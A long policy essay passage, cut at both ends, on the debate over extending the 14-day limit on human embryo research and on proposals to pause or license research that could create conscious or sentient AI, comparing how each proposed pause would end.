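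Some of the same people also advise governments. Lovell-Badge has served unpaid on the British regulator's scientific advisory committee since 2006, as he declared in *New guidelines for stem cell and embryo research from the ISSCR*, which he wrote with Anthony and Morrison. He gave his 2022 presentation on the limit to that committee. This is normal in a small field and he was open about it, but a regulator that consults both the society's guidelines and its own advisers may hear from the same person twice. Only Parliament can change the limit in Britain, so elected politicians who had no part in either body would still have to agree.

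### Countries without a law

The article from the Royal Society of Canada warned that countries without relevant laws or guidelines could become havens for embryo research past day 14. Before 2021, a laboratory in such a country would have breached the main international guidelines by going past that limit. Afterwards, it could claim to be following them if a review committee had approved the work and could point to public support.

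Niakan replied that nobody could start an experiment past day 14 without approval. The Independent reported her as saying that the ISSCR itself would have to approve it, along with the relevant regulators. The guidelines give the society no such power and leave the decision to whichever institutional, local or national body reviews such research. In the United States, a privately funded scientist might need to convince only a university committee. Some universities would refuse, if only to protect their reputations, but the guidelines no longer give them a fixed limit to cite.

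Japan and China also had no statutory limit, but set one in guidelines. *Survey of Japanese researchers and the public* reports that Japan's fourteen-day limit appears in several sets of government guidelines, some of which are not linked to any law. The government could therefore relax some of them without a vote in parliament. The society's decision did not automatically change these guidelines, and researchers responded by surveying scientists and the public about culturing embryos for longer. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a paper on the Chinese rules, describes an international debate in which some scholars wanted to keep the limit until there had been a wider discussion.

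There is no published evidence that a haven has appeared. *The beginning of becoming a human*, a 2024 review, found that every report of long embryo culture stated when the experiment stopped, and that researchers had so far faithfully destroyed the embryos. A laboratory that went further might not have published its work, and no national inspector oversees privately funded American laboratories. Still, most scientists would have little reason to keep such an experiment secret, because the usual reward is a paper in a leading journal.

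The absence of havens may also have a technical explanation. In 2021 the society's working group thought it should be feasible to culture human embryos past day 14, because other scientists had done so with monkey embryos. But according to the guidelines published at the same time, this was not yet technically feasible, and the 2025 edition repeats the point. If that is right, researchers have not yet had an opportunity to use the freedom the society gave them. The 14-day limit went untested for decades for the same reason, and five years without a known breach show little about what laboratories will do once they can culture embryos for longer.

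## 2021 to 2026: regulators propose 28 days while the law stays at fourteen

When the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed its 14-day limit in 2021, it left each country to hold a public debate and decide whether to allow longer embryo culture. Britain and the Netherlands went furthest toward a longer limit, with official advisers in both countries recommending 28 days by the end of 2024. By December 2026, neither country had extended its legal limit beyond 14 days.

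### Asking the public

The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of British scientists who study the earliest stages of human life, worried that new discoveries could put research out of step with what society expected. In 2023 it commissioned a public dialogue with Sciencewise, which the national research funder runs to support public discussion of science policy.

Seventy people took part for 15 hours each. They met scientists, ethicists, policy makers and people with personal experience, such as donating embryos after IVF. BBC Science Focus reported that most came to support some extension or modification of the 14-day limit, provided that it came with strict regulation and that the new rules respected the embryo. They also strongly wanted embryo models to be regulated.

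This is weaker support for 28 days than it may seem, because "extension or modification" could mean two more days, two more weeks or a system of individual permits, and seventy people are too few to show how the country would divide. The organisers called the results an initial snapshot and recommended wider conversations. They also represented scientists who might benefit from a longer limit, though that does not explain why the participants asked for more regulation. The most useful finding is probably that participants were willing to move the limit if they could trust the system around it, which is close to what the Warnock Committee assumed about the public in 1984.

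Polls reach more people but give them less time to think. In January 2017 YouGov surveyed about 1,700 people for the BBC. It found that 48% favoured raising the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep fourteen, 10% wanted a total ban on embryo research and 23% did not know. Many respondents had probably never thought about the limit before. The published categories also included no limit between fourteen and 28 days, so some of the 48% may have preferred one of 18 or 21 days.

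### Two official recommendations

The Dutch Health Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament, recommended 28 days in October 2023. It argued that research on the third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders. It thought that scientists can instead study later stages in tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy.

The politics of the Dutch bill on creating embryos suggest why legislators did not adopt the recommendation. The fourteen-day limit was useful to the bill's supporters, who wanted to relax a different part of the law. They could say that the bill kept the limit, forbade implanting the embryos and, as Infobae reported, did not legalise reproductive cloning or heritable changes to the genome. A longer limit would have removed one of those assurances and might have lost them the Senate vote, which they won by three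 votes.

In Britain, the HFEA asked the government in 2023 to modernise the 1990 Act. In November 2024, its board recommended a longer limit on embryo research. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the proposed limit was 28 days, although the HFEA did not give a number in its announcement.

Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that researchers were increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days. He thought that studying them past that point could provide valuable information for the purposes the law already allows, and that extending the limit would help science and clinical innovation continue to flourish in Britain. He added that the embryo's special status would remain a guiding principle, because its potential makes it different from all other human tissue.

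Thompson's claim about what researchers can do goes beyond the published evidence, which includes no human embryo culture past day 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote more cautiously, on a web page updated in December 2026, that scientific advances "may make it possible". Thompson's appeal to special status also does little to settle the limit. The Warnock Committee used the same idea both to permit research and to restrict it, so someone who accepts that embryos have a special status still needs another reason to choose between 14 and 28 days.

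### Why 28 days

The bioethicists John Appleby and Annelien Bredenoord had already proposed 28 days in a 2018 journal article, and later advocates have mostly relied on the same reasons. These concern what happens in the two extra weeks, what scientists can study afterwards and when an embryo might begin to feel.

Gastrulation takes up most of the third week. At about day 20, paired blocks of tissue that will become vertebrae and muscle begin to form along the back. The heart, still a simple tube, starts to beat at about day 22. The neural tube closes over the following days, and buds appear for the arms and then the legs. By day 28 the embryo is a curled body about four millimetres long.

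Several serious birth defects begin in this period. If the rear part of the neural tube fails to close, the child has spina bifida. Early heart development can also go wrong. Folic acid helps prevent neural tube defects, and doctors advise women to start taking it before they conceive because the tube closes before many women know they are pregnant.

Scientists rarely see embryos from the third week of development, because a woman has to know that she is pregnant before she can end the pregnancy and donate the tissue. Researchers often call the third and fourth weeks a "black box". In 2021 Tyser, Srinivas and colleagues published a paper in Nature on the gene activity of about 1,200 cells from a single embryo of 16 to 19 days, which a woman had donated after a termination.

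The best reason for stopping at 28 days is that donated tissue becomes easier to obtain after about four weeks, so scientists need embryos from the third and fourth weeks more than from the two weeks after. A 28-day limit also fits the existing British principle that scientists may use embryos only if they cannot get the same result in another way, since from the fifth week they often can.

The neural tube has an opening at each end until it closes. It is easier for embryologists to see that these openings have gone than to detect the first trace of a primitive streak, which experts have disagreed about. Parliament could therefore combine 28 days with the closure of the neural tube, as it combined 14 days with the streak in 1990. But an embryo in a dish may develop slowly or abnormally, and its tube might never close, so inspectors would still have to rely mainly on the count of days.

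A closed neural tube is still far from a working brain, so it does not enable an embryo to feel anything. Some researchers think a fetus could feel pain from about twelve weeks of pregnancy, which is ten weeks after fertilisation. A 28-day limit would fall six weeks before that point, and more than four months before the more common estimate of about 24 weeks of pregnancy.

### Objections to 28 days

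Some people accepted fourteen days because they thought that an individual begins to develop at the primitive streak. They have no reason to accept 28, because on their view the individual has existed for two weeks by then. Advocates of the longer limit have to give up this argument, and it is hard to find another that supports stopping at 28 days. The absence of feeling would justify a limit several weeks later. The supply of donated tissue supports roughly the right date, but only because of what researchers currently need, which can change. Because donated tissue has stopped developing, scientists may one day argue that only a living embryo can answer their questions about the sixth week.

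Defenders of 28 days can reply that the two reasons are stronger together. The scientific need drops sharply at that point, and an embryo cannot feel until well after it. This gives defenders a reason to stop at the new limit, which they need to answer the slippery-slope objection. The weakness of this reply is that the public has to accept the scientists' own account of what they need. The Warnock Committee could justify fourteen days by the fact that an embryo can no longer split into twins after about that point, which is true whatever researchers want.

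The embryo's appearance could also matter. Several American states ban most abortions once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, which shows how much a heartbeat means to some people. A heartbeat is not evidence of feeling, so a limit that follows the science might reasonably ignore it. But the limit was originally meant partly to reassure the public, and research on an embryo with a beating heart may be harder to defend than research on a flat disc of cells.

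People who oppose all embryo research think destroying an embryo is as wrong on day 6 as on day 28, so to them a longer limit does not make the treatment of any single embryo much worse. Their practical worry is that more embryos would be used. New kinds of experiment would create new demand, and the longest cultures would probably use up many embryos because only a few would survive to the end.

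Supporters of an extension also disagree about how far to go at once. Hyun and colleagues favoured small steps, but in Britain each step might need its own Act of Parliament. A single move to 28 days would avoid this, though Parliament would be permitting two weeks of development that nobody has observed in a cultured human embryo. Monkey cultures have stopped short of day 28, so the new limit might go untested for years, as the old one did.

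### The British government finds no time

On 4 June 2026 Ruth Deech, a former chairwoman of the HFEA, opened a House of Lords debate on whether the law on fertility treatment was adequate. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), she describes the job as explaining the science and its ethical problems to the public in language everyone could understand. Her motion, of a kind peers use to discuss a subject, could not change the law.

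In its briefing for the debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA described much of the 1990 Act as still fit for purpose and other parts as increasingly out of date, beginning with patient safety. Deech asked the government to set up a select committee to examine the regulator's proposals, according to the Progress Educational Trust (PET).

Peers divided their attention between embryo research and patients' problems, including expensive treatments with little evidence behind them, the collapse of an online fertility company and the law on surrogacy, according to Mondaq's *House of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. They also discussed a proposal to let people donate embryos to research without consenting to each named project. This could make embryos easier to obtain for longer experiments, but donors would no longer know exactly what they were agreeing to. Someone willing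 to support research on the first week of development might object to growing an embryo for four weeks.

Robert Winston, a fertility specialist, said that his laboratory had received a "fantastic review" from HFEA inspectors one year and a "terrible review" the next, only because the examiners were different, and that a close colleague had given up embryo research as a result. The inspectors may have seen it differently, but if Winston was right, his experience strengthens the case for a limit in days, since inspectors who disagree about the quality of a laboratory can still agree on a date.

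Baroness Blake of Leeds, answering for the government, said that it could not reform the Act in the current session because parliamentary time was short and it had other priorities, but that it was considering options for legislation. Mondaq reports that Deech was disappointed and repeated her request for a select committee, along with a draft bill.

The government declined to spend time on the Act but did not reject a longer limit. Because the Act has no review clause, the limit stays at fourteen days for as long as this continues. Including the limit in a broad bill on fertility treatment might eventually bring it before Parliament, but ministers who wanted the rest of the bill to pass quickly would have a reason to leave the limit out, as happened with the Dutch bill.

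### The Nuffield Council's review

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics started a review of the limit in early 2025. According to its briefing, it intends to set out the options and their consequences for the government without recommending one. The Council reviewed the science between March and July 2025 and the ethics between May and October, then held a public dialogue. Finally, a working group was to weigh all the evidence.

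Wellcome, a charity and one of Britain's largest funders of medical research, pays for the review and shares the cost of the dialogue with Sciencewise. Wellcome also supports scientists who study early development, so critics could question this funding. The Council set up an independent oversight group to check that the materials were balanced, and hired a separate firm to evaluate the process. Nick Hopwood, a historian of science at Cambridge, chairs the oversight group. Its members include ethicists, clinicians, a consultant on faith and dialogue, and Marta Shahbazi, lead author of the 2016 Cambridge paper on growing embryos to day 13.

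The dialogue began with Community Conversations, a series of workshops, interviews and drop-in sessions for people who tend to be overlooked in medical research or who had relevant experience. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026), 135 people had taken part by February 2026. The Citizens' Summit followed, with more than 100 participants who broadly reflected the population. They spent 25 hours over six sessions, four online and two in person, learning about the subject, discussing it and drawing conclusions.

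The polling company Ipsos recruited the Summit's participants from a randomly sampled panel of 25,000 people. Nobody could volunteer, and each participant received £540, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule*. Random recruitment and payment matter here because people with strong views about embryos are the most likely to give up 25 hours without pay. The Summit was larger than the 2023 dialogue and gave each person ten more hours.

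The organisers used fictional scenes to show how different rules might affect people's lives. In one, a father and daughter, David and Maya, disagree about embryo research and the place of their Christian faith. In another, Amara and her aunt Rosemary, a doctor, discuss new research into repeated miscarriage. Stories like these make a technical question easier to discuss, but they can also influence the answer. They can create sympathy for a woman who has lost pregnancies but cannot include an embryo as a character, so it was important that the scenes also included religious doubts.

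The participants did not vote, so the dialogue produced no figure such as "60% want 28 days" that politicians could quote without the reasons behind it. It can show which considerations people found important and which assurances they would want, but readers have to trust the organisers' summary because there is no count to check it against.

Some hints about the results are already public in the minutes of the oversight group's meeting of 28 April 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). Ipsos told the group that the values and principles that emerged from the Community Conversations and the Summit were strongly aligned. Members asked whether participants had changed their minds, and if so why. They also advised including the views of people who wanted a lower limit or none. This would help the Council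 avoid the complaint that the Canadian critics of the stem cell society made in 2021, that its proposed debate considered only a longer limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics first planned to publish its findings in the summer of 2026, then moved the date to the autumn. Ipsos was to deliver the dialogue report at the end of July, and the Council intended to publish it on the same day as its own final report. The Council does not appear to have published either report, or any policy options, by 4 December 2026. Its only substantial publications from the project so far are two background papers from November 2025, one on the science and one on the ethics. In the ethics paper, the Council left its conclusions for the final report.

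### Embryo models and a limit in days

An embryo model does not begin with fertilisation, so there is no obvious day to start counting from. In 2023 a team under Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported human models that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. A regulator applying a 14-day limit would allow the team six more days if it counted days in the dish, but none if it compared the models with natural embryos.

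The primitive streak does not solve the problem either. In 2020 Naomi Moris and colleagues at Cambridge grew human stem cells for three days into gastruloids, elongated clumps that organise some of their tissues as an embryo does. The gastruloids' gene activity resembled that of an embryo of about three weeks, but they had no brain region and no tissues that could form a placenta. Under a strict reading of the 14-day limit, such a structure would have been too old almost as soon as it formed, though few people would think it needed an embryo's protection.

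A sensible rule therefore has to consider what a structure could become as well as what it resembles. The decisive test of what a human model could become would be to put it into a uterus, which scientists' guidelines forbid, but animal experiments offer indirect evidence. In 2023 a team in China transferred monkey embryo models into females. A few of the monkeys showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus developed. The same year, Nicolas Rivron, Moris and others proposed that regulators watch such experiments and start treating human models as embryos if the animal versions proved able to develop into healthy young.

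The stem cell society's 2025 guidelines leave open when a model becomes an embryo. They drop the 2021 distinction between models of the whole embryo and simpler ones, so every three-dimensional embryo model needs a clear scientific reason, a defined end point and suitable oversight. Scientists may not transfer a model into a human or animal uterus, or grow it to the point where it might survive as a living being.

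British law gives scientists little guidance on embryo models, because the 1990 Act defines an embryo only as "a live human embryo". Today's models are treated as falling outside that definition, but a court might disagree about a more complete one. The Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code of practice in 2024. In July 2025 Baroness Merron, a health minister, told Parliament that the government had not formally assessed how to regulate embryo models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

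The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that the code is a good start but may not be enough. It fears a public outcry if scientists develop models that can, for example, feel pain. It has asked Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to ban transferring models into people or animals for reproduction, and to create a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials would try out flexible rules under supervision. It thinks that regulating models as embryos would be disproportionate and would not address the ethical questions that models raise. But a statute declaring the two distinct would still apply if a future model could do everything an embryo can, so the law would need some way to reopen the question.

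Australian law defines embryos broadly, including those that arise without fertilisation if they have the potential to develop as far as the primitive streak. In 2021 scientists at Monash University announced that they had turned reprogrammed skin cells into structures resembling blastocysts, which they called iBlastoids. The national committee that licenses embryo research decided that these were embryos in law, so anyone making them needed a licence and had to obey the 14-day limit. According to the Nuffield Council, this interpretation has effectively halted research on embryo models in Australia. The definition covered new techniques, as legislators had intended, but it also covered structures that nobody had shown could become a fetus.

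As a compromise, the Dutch government's bill would subtract an embryo model's estimated age from the fourteen days. This would close the gap that the Weizmann experiment exposed, but experts would have to agree on each model's apparent age, and a limit in days was meant to avoid that kind of judgement. The next revision of French bioethics law may also address embryo models. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the revision might change for embryos and embryo models.

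Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells are easier to fit under the existing limit, because an embryo made with them would still begin at fertilisation. Scientists cannot yet make usable human ones, though some predict they will in about seven years. In 2025 a Japanese government advisory panel accepted that researchers could create embryos from such cells, provided they grew them for no more than fourteen days and never transferred them to a uterus.

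Researchers are also trying to decide which features of an embryo model matter morally. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents a new ethical framework by Moris and colleagues. Knowing which features matter would help legislators more than another number of days would, because they could write a limit that applied to any structure with those features, however scientists had made it.

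### Recommendations and laws since 2021

The table separates what advisers recommended from what legislators and governments did.

| Date | Who acted | Recommendation or decision | Effect on the 14-day limit in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | International Society for Stem Cell Research | Removed the fixed limit from its guidelines | None |
| August 2021 | French Parliament | Revised its bioethics law | Fourteen days entered French law for the first time |
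| October 2023 | Participants in the British public dialogue | Most supported some extension or modification | None |
| October 2023 | Dutch Health Council | Recommended 28 days | None |
| November 2024 | HFEA | Recommended extending the limit, reportedly to 28 days | None |
| 2024 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Recommended separate legal rules for embryo models | None |
| 2025 | International Society for Stem Cell Research | Required a defined end point for every three-dimensional embryo model | None |
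| 2 June 2026 | Dutch lower house | Passed a bill covering some embryo models | Bill keeps fourteen days |
| 4 June 2026 | British government | Declined to reform the 1990 Act in the current session | Stays at fourteen days |
| 10 November 2026 | Dutch Senate | Approved the creation of embryos for research | Stays at fourteen days, including for these embryos |
| Early December 2026 | Nuffield Council on Bioethics | Final report on the options still awaited | None |

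## Proposals to pause the creation of sentient AI, and how each says the pause would end

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that could make machines conscious. He had made the same case for more than a decade, including in a 2017 lecture at the European Parliament. Several later authors responded, some arguing against the ban and others proposing milder measures.

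### Metzinger's argument

Metzinger would ban all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" what he calls synthetic phenomenology, meaning consciousness in systems that biological evolution did not produce. His ban is wider than a ban on sentient AI, because a system with experiences counts as conscious even if none of them feel good or bad. He also wants more research on artificial suffering to guide changes to the ban.

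Metzinger starts from the principle that every being that can suffer matters morally, whether it is made of cells or circuits. Butlin and Lappas (2025) note in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* that some philosophers regard this view as orthodox. Metzinger also makes the more controversial claim that only sentient beings matter morally, but the case for a ban doesn't depend on it.

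He also thinks preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness, and that nobody should therefore risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Someone who gives happiness equal weight would also have to count the good experiences machines might have, and could conclude that the research is worth the risk.

Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether machines will become conscious. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (a 2024 article) calls his proposal unsound because it rests on a category error, treating something as a kind of thing it is not. The article takes him to predict human-like suffering on a global scale. But his argument needs only the possibility of suffering, and he thinks machines might suffer in ways people could not imagine. To refute this part of the argument, a critic would have to show that conscious machines are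 impossible or too unlikely to worry about.

The risk is unusual because of the possible scale of the suffering. Metzinger thinks conscious machines could one day far outnumber people, and that developers might have a commercial reason to make them suffer. Frustration drives animals to learn, and a machine that could not ignore its frustration might learn faster than one that could. The British philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, compares this to factory farming. He asks whether readers would, if they could, go back to the 1950s and stop the breeding of very fast-growing chickens for intensive farms. The comparison shows how hard it is to end a profitable practice once it is established, but it is less useful for judging how likely machines are to suffer, since chickens were already known to be capable of suffering.

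Metzinger finally argues that nobody can calculate the risk, because no good theory of consciousness or suffering applies to machines as well as animals. He concludes that it is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude. The same reasoning might justify restricting research on plants and bacteria, since nobody can say for certain that they feel nothing, yet few people want such restrictions. Birch gives a good reply to this objection. Scientists understand the inner workings of plants and single cells fairly well and have no reason to expect them to change quickly, whereas AI changes fast and its workings are obscure.

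Another answer is to estimate the probability that an AI system will be conscious. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that a risk deserves attention even when its probability is well below 0.1%. They also argue that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is much higher than that. Their estimate depends on how much weight one gives competing theories of consciousness, so it won't persuade someone confident that those theories are wrong.

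### Which research the moratorium would stop

Metzinger's ban covers people who aim to create artificial consciousness and people who knowingly risk it. Birch objects that most AI researchers do not believe they are running this risk, so they could not be running it knowingly. He also doubts that knowledge should matter, because a drunk driver who thinks he is driving safely is still reckless.

The knowledge requirement could also discourage companies from investigating whether their systems might be conscious, because a company that investigated and found reasons for concern would be at greater risk of prosecution than one that never investigated.

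If the requirement were dropped, legislators would have to define which research is dangerous. Courts can judge dangerous driving because people understand driving, but nobody understands sentience well enough to set a similar standard. Birch considers a ban on work that has a clear route to sentience according to current theories. The ban would cover copying an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron, evolving virtual nervous systems, and building a small version of the mechanism that a theory identifies with consciousness.

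This ban would cover some very simple programs whose designers think them far too simple to feel anything, but not large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have caused most of the public argument about AI sentience. If legislators added those models, the ban would cover almost the entire AI industry. Birch still thinks a moratorium is probably the safest option, but he doubts that such a drastic measure is necessary.

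Metzinger's wording works best against researchers who say openly that they want to build a conscious machine. Some do, to study consciousness or because they expect it to make AI more capable. But Butlin and Lappas argue that developers may well create conscious systems by accident while pursuing better performance. Their example is Perceiver, whose designers unintentionally reproduced parts of a "global workspace", the mechanism that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. A ban that depends on intent or knowledge would not stop such accidents.

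### "Until we know what we are doing"

Metzinger proposes a ban until 2050 but expects the continuing research to lead to changes, which might include repealing the ban earlier or keeping it in force afterwards. In his last sentence, he calls for a moratorium until 2050 "or until we know what we are doing". He does not explain why he chose 2050.

The 2050 date in Metzinger's proposed ban does not fit his argument well, because people may understand consciousness and suffering no better by then than they do now. He does not say whether the ban would then expire or continue until understanding improved, who would decide, or what people would need to have learned.

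Birch doubts that there will ever be a definitive test for sentience, because experts will probably always disagree about theories of consciousness and the evidence always consists of many inconclusive pieces. If he is right, a ban that lasted until experts agreed would be permanent.

Metzinger offers something more specific in the technical part of his paper, where he lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

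- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own.
- It can have states that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and cannot step back from them.

According to Metzinger, a system that does not meet all of these conditions cannot suffer. In principle, developers could therefore earn an exemption by showing that their system did not meet one of them. The conditions also suggest that a later version of the ban could cover only systems with a sense of self, since a conscious system without one could not suffer. Metzinger says that deliberately creating artificial selves should be a "red line", but he does not turn the conditions into legal exemptions.

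Such exemptions would face two difficulties. The conditions come from Metzinger's own theory of the self, which other researchers may reject. Systems that cannot suffer might also be less useful. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a machine could keep the function of pain, which is to steer behaviour, without the suffering. Two researchers whom Metzinger quotes, Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman, think this may be possible but concede that it could need more computing power. If the function does depend on suffering, companies would have a commercial reason to include the condition they were supposed to leave out.

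The research needed to end the ban may be dangerous. Metzinger warns of a "diabolic dialectic" in which work meant to prevent artificial suffering causes the first case of it. He also accepts that a better understanding of suffering could help people who want to inflict it.

Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's moratorium for a related reason. They think developers could learn from research on AI consciousness how to build useful systems that are not conscious, and that real progress will probably require building experimental systems that might be. They describe his proposal as a ban on AI consciousness research, but it exempts theoretical work and brain research, and he wants more of both. The disagreement is about whether scientists can learn enough without building systems that might be conscious. If scientists can't, Metzinger's ban would prevent the discoveries that were supposed to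 end it.

A global ban would need governments to enforce it, but Metzinger has little faith in them. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and reports that, after a short discussion, the group removed artificial suffering and other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought the subject would hurt their marketing. He concluded that scientists would have to find a workable solution themselves before politicians could deal with the problem.

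His concerns have since broadened. In *Applied ethics* he does not repeat his demand for a ban lasting until 2050. He says the most immediate risk is that many people will falsely believe machines are conscious, and he suggests forbidding language models from calling themselves "I".

### Licences and codes of practice

Birch thinks regulation should "run ahead" of the technology, meaning it should be stricter than current AI systems alone would justify and take account of what they may plausibly become. The first AI system with a serious claim to sentience could appear suddenly, as the atomic bomb did to people outside the Manhattan Project.

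He proposes licences instead of a ban. A company would need one if its work created even a small risk of producing a "sentience candidate", a system that might be sentient according to credible theories. The company's intentions would not matter. To get a licence, it would have to follow a code of good practice, for which Birch makes four tentative suggestions:

- The company would write a justification weighing the benefits against the risks.
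- An independent panel would assess it.
- The company would immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals.
- It would disclose how many possible candidates it was creating, and of what kind.

Birch models his licensing proposal on the British system for animal experiments, in which panel members must keep the research plans they review confidential. He admits that licensing has the same problem of scope as a moratorium, because a rule covering "even a small risk" could apply to the whole industry. He thinks this matters less if licensing only requires following a code. The greater practical obstacle may be that AI companies resist disclosing their work.

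Birch's scheme has no end date because it does not suspend any research. He would ask citizens' assemblies to judge proposals like his and Metzinger's, partly by whether each precaution is adequate and whether a less harmful one would do. Metzinger wants the ban first and the detailed rules later, while Birch would write the rules as research continues, because he thinks it could have large benefits. For example, scientists might experiment on simulated nervous systems instead of living animals, provided that regulators protected the simulations too.

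Birch also discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to test advanced AI for consciousness routinely and give any system that might be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch replies that nobody has adequate tests. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can produce the behaviour people associate with feeling whether or not they feel anything. He adds that equal protection means little in countries where laboratory animals have hardly any.

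### Avoiding doubtful cases

The American philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that if an AI system deserved moral consideration, people would probably owe it more for having created it. Their later chapter, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, proposes four policies for AI design, two of them precautionary.

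Schwitzgebel's best-known precaution, the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, advises developers to avoid "creating AI systems whose moral standing is unclear" and to build only systems that are clearly not conscious or that clearly deserve moral consideration as sentient beings. *Linkpost Eric Schwitzgebel AI systems must not confuse users* (an online forum post) quotes this wording and explains that either way of treating a doubtful system could be catastrophic if repeated at scale. People may cause great suffering by treating a sentient system as a tool, or sacrifice human interests for nothing by treating an insentient one as a person.

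In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Few researchers agreed, but *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) says it is unclear exactly what the model lacked. If future systems appear to plead for their rights, some reasonable people will want to respect those pleas.

The policy of the excluded middle restricts only AI systems whose sentience is in doubt, so a developer could still build a machine that was clearly sentient. The restriction on a type of system therefore ends once people know whether that type is sentient. But Schwitzgebel doesn't say how much agreement would make a case clear. Experts who think that only living things can be conscious would say that every computer program is clearly not conscious, while others would call many of the same programs doubtful.

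Developers may also be unable to build clearly sentient AI without first building systems whose sentience is in doubt. If consciousness comes in degrees, or if understanding of it grows slowly, the first sentient systems are likely to be doubtful cases.

### Research principles with a pause for accidents

Butlin and Lappas want organisations that do advanced AI research to adopt five principles voluntarily and announce them publicly, although investors or funders could also require them. Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a London company that works on AI consciousness, so he has a professional interest in the research continuing, though the principles would rule out a good deal of it.

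Under these principles, an organisation could try to build a conscious system only if the work contributed significantly to preventing the mistreatment of such systems or to understanding their risks and benefits, and only if it had effective ways to minimise suffering, such as running fewer copies for less time. Butlin and Lappas borrow from the rules for animal experiments, which require researchers to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce the harm to each. They think only strong evidence of enormous benefits could justify deploying probably conscious systems widely, and they are sceptical of anyone who promises such benefits.

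Butlin and Lappas also propose that an organisation should generally stop work on a system, and not deploy it, if it comes to believe it has accidentally made the system conscious. This deals with accidents better than Metzinger's ban, which applies only to deliberate or knowing risks, but the organisation itself would decide whether the pause applied. Butlin and Lappas want outside experts to audit its assessments of consciousness and advise on whether to proceed. They do not say what would allow work to resume.

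The principles apply to "the current phase of AI development", which covers the period up to the first reactions to plausibly conscious AI. Butlin and Lappas expect that people will need different principles once they can build systems they are confident will be conscious, and that building such systems for other purposes might then be permissible. They set no date for this change and don't say who would decide that the phase is over.

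Their advice conflicts with Schwitzgebel's on one point. They recommend moving gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and studying each before building the next, so that nobody is surprised by a system with a much richer inner life than expected. Researchers who did this would build the doubtful cases that Schwitzgebel tells them to avoid. They may learn more this way, but following Schwitzgebel's advice may be better for avoiding a public dispute over systems whose status nobody can settle.

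### Bills to pause advanced AI in 2026

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have recently proposed bans on superintelligent AI for a different reason, the fear that it could escape human control, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan humanity's destruction, and temporarily stop development of the most advanced systems below that level. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

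The bill's definitions concern ability and danger rather than feeling, so it would ban a superintelligent machine that felt nothing but might allow a simple one that suffered. Metzinger had already warned that fairly unintelligent systems might suffer intensely.

The temporary pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This condition is easier to verify than "until we know what we are doing", but it depends on officials doing their jobs, not on anyone learning more about AI. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, as happened unintentionally when the American Ethics Advisory Board lapsed in 1980. It could also shorten the pause by quickly publishing weak rules, and developers could then create sentient AI even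 if nobody had examined whether it would suffer.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it restricts | Knowledge or intent required | How long | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger, 2021 | Research that could create artificial consciousness | Aiming at it or knowingly risking it | Until 2050, unless revised | Better understanding, with no stated test | Not stated |
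| Birch, 2024 | Unlicensed work that might create a sentience candidate | None | No time limit | Not stated | Independent panels for projects, with citizens' assemblies judging the policy |
| Schwitzgebel's excluded middle | AI whose moral standing is unclear | None | Not stated | Clarity about the system's moral standing | Not stated |
| Butlin and Lappas, 2025: conditions on research | Building conscious AI without a protective or scientific purpose | Aiming to build it or expecting to | The "current phase" | Not stated | Each organisation, with outside experts |
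| Butlin and Lappas, 2025: pause after an accident | Further work on the system and its deployment | Believing that it is conscious | Not stated | Not stated | Each organisation, with outside experts |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | The most advanced AI, regardless of sentience | Not reported | Until the end condition is met | A staffed department and written safety rules | The new department |

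Only Metzinger gives a date, and only the bill names an event that an outsider could check. The other proposals are vague about the end partly because they do not stop all research, which made it less necessary to specify when research could resume.

### People who think sentient AI is impossible or remote

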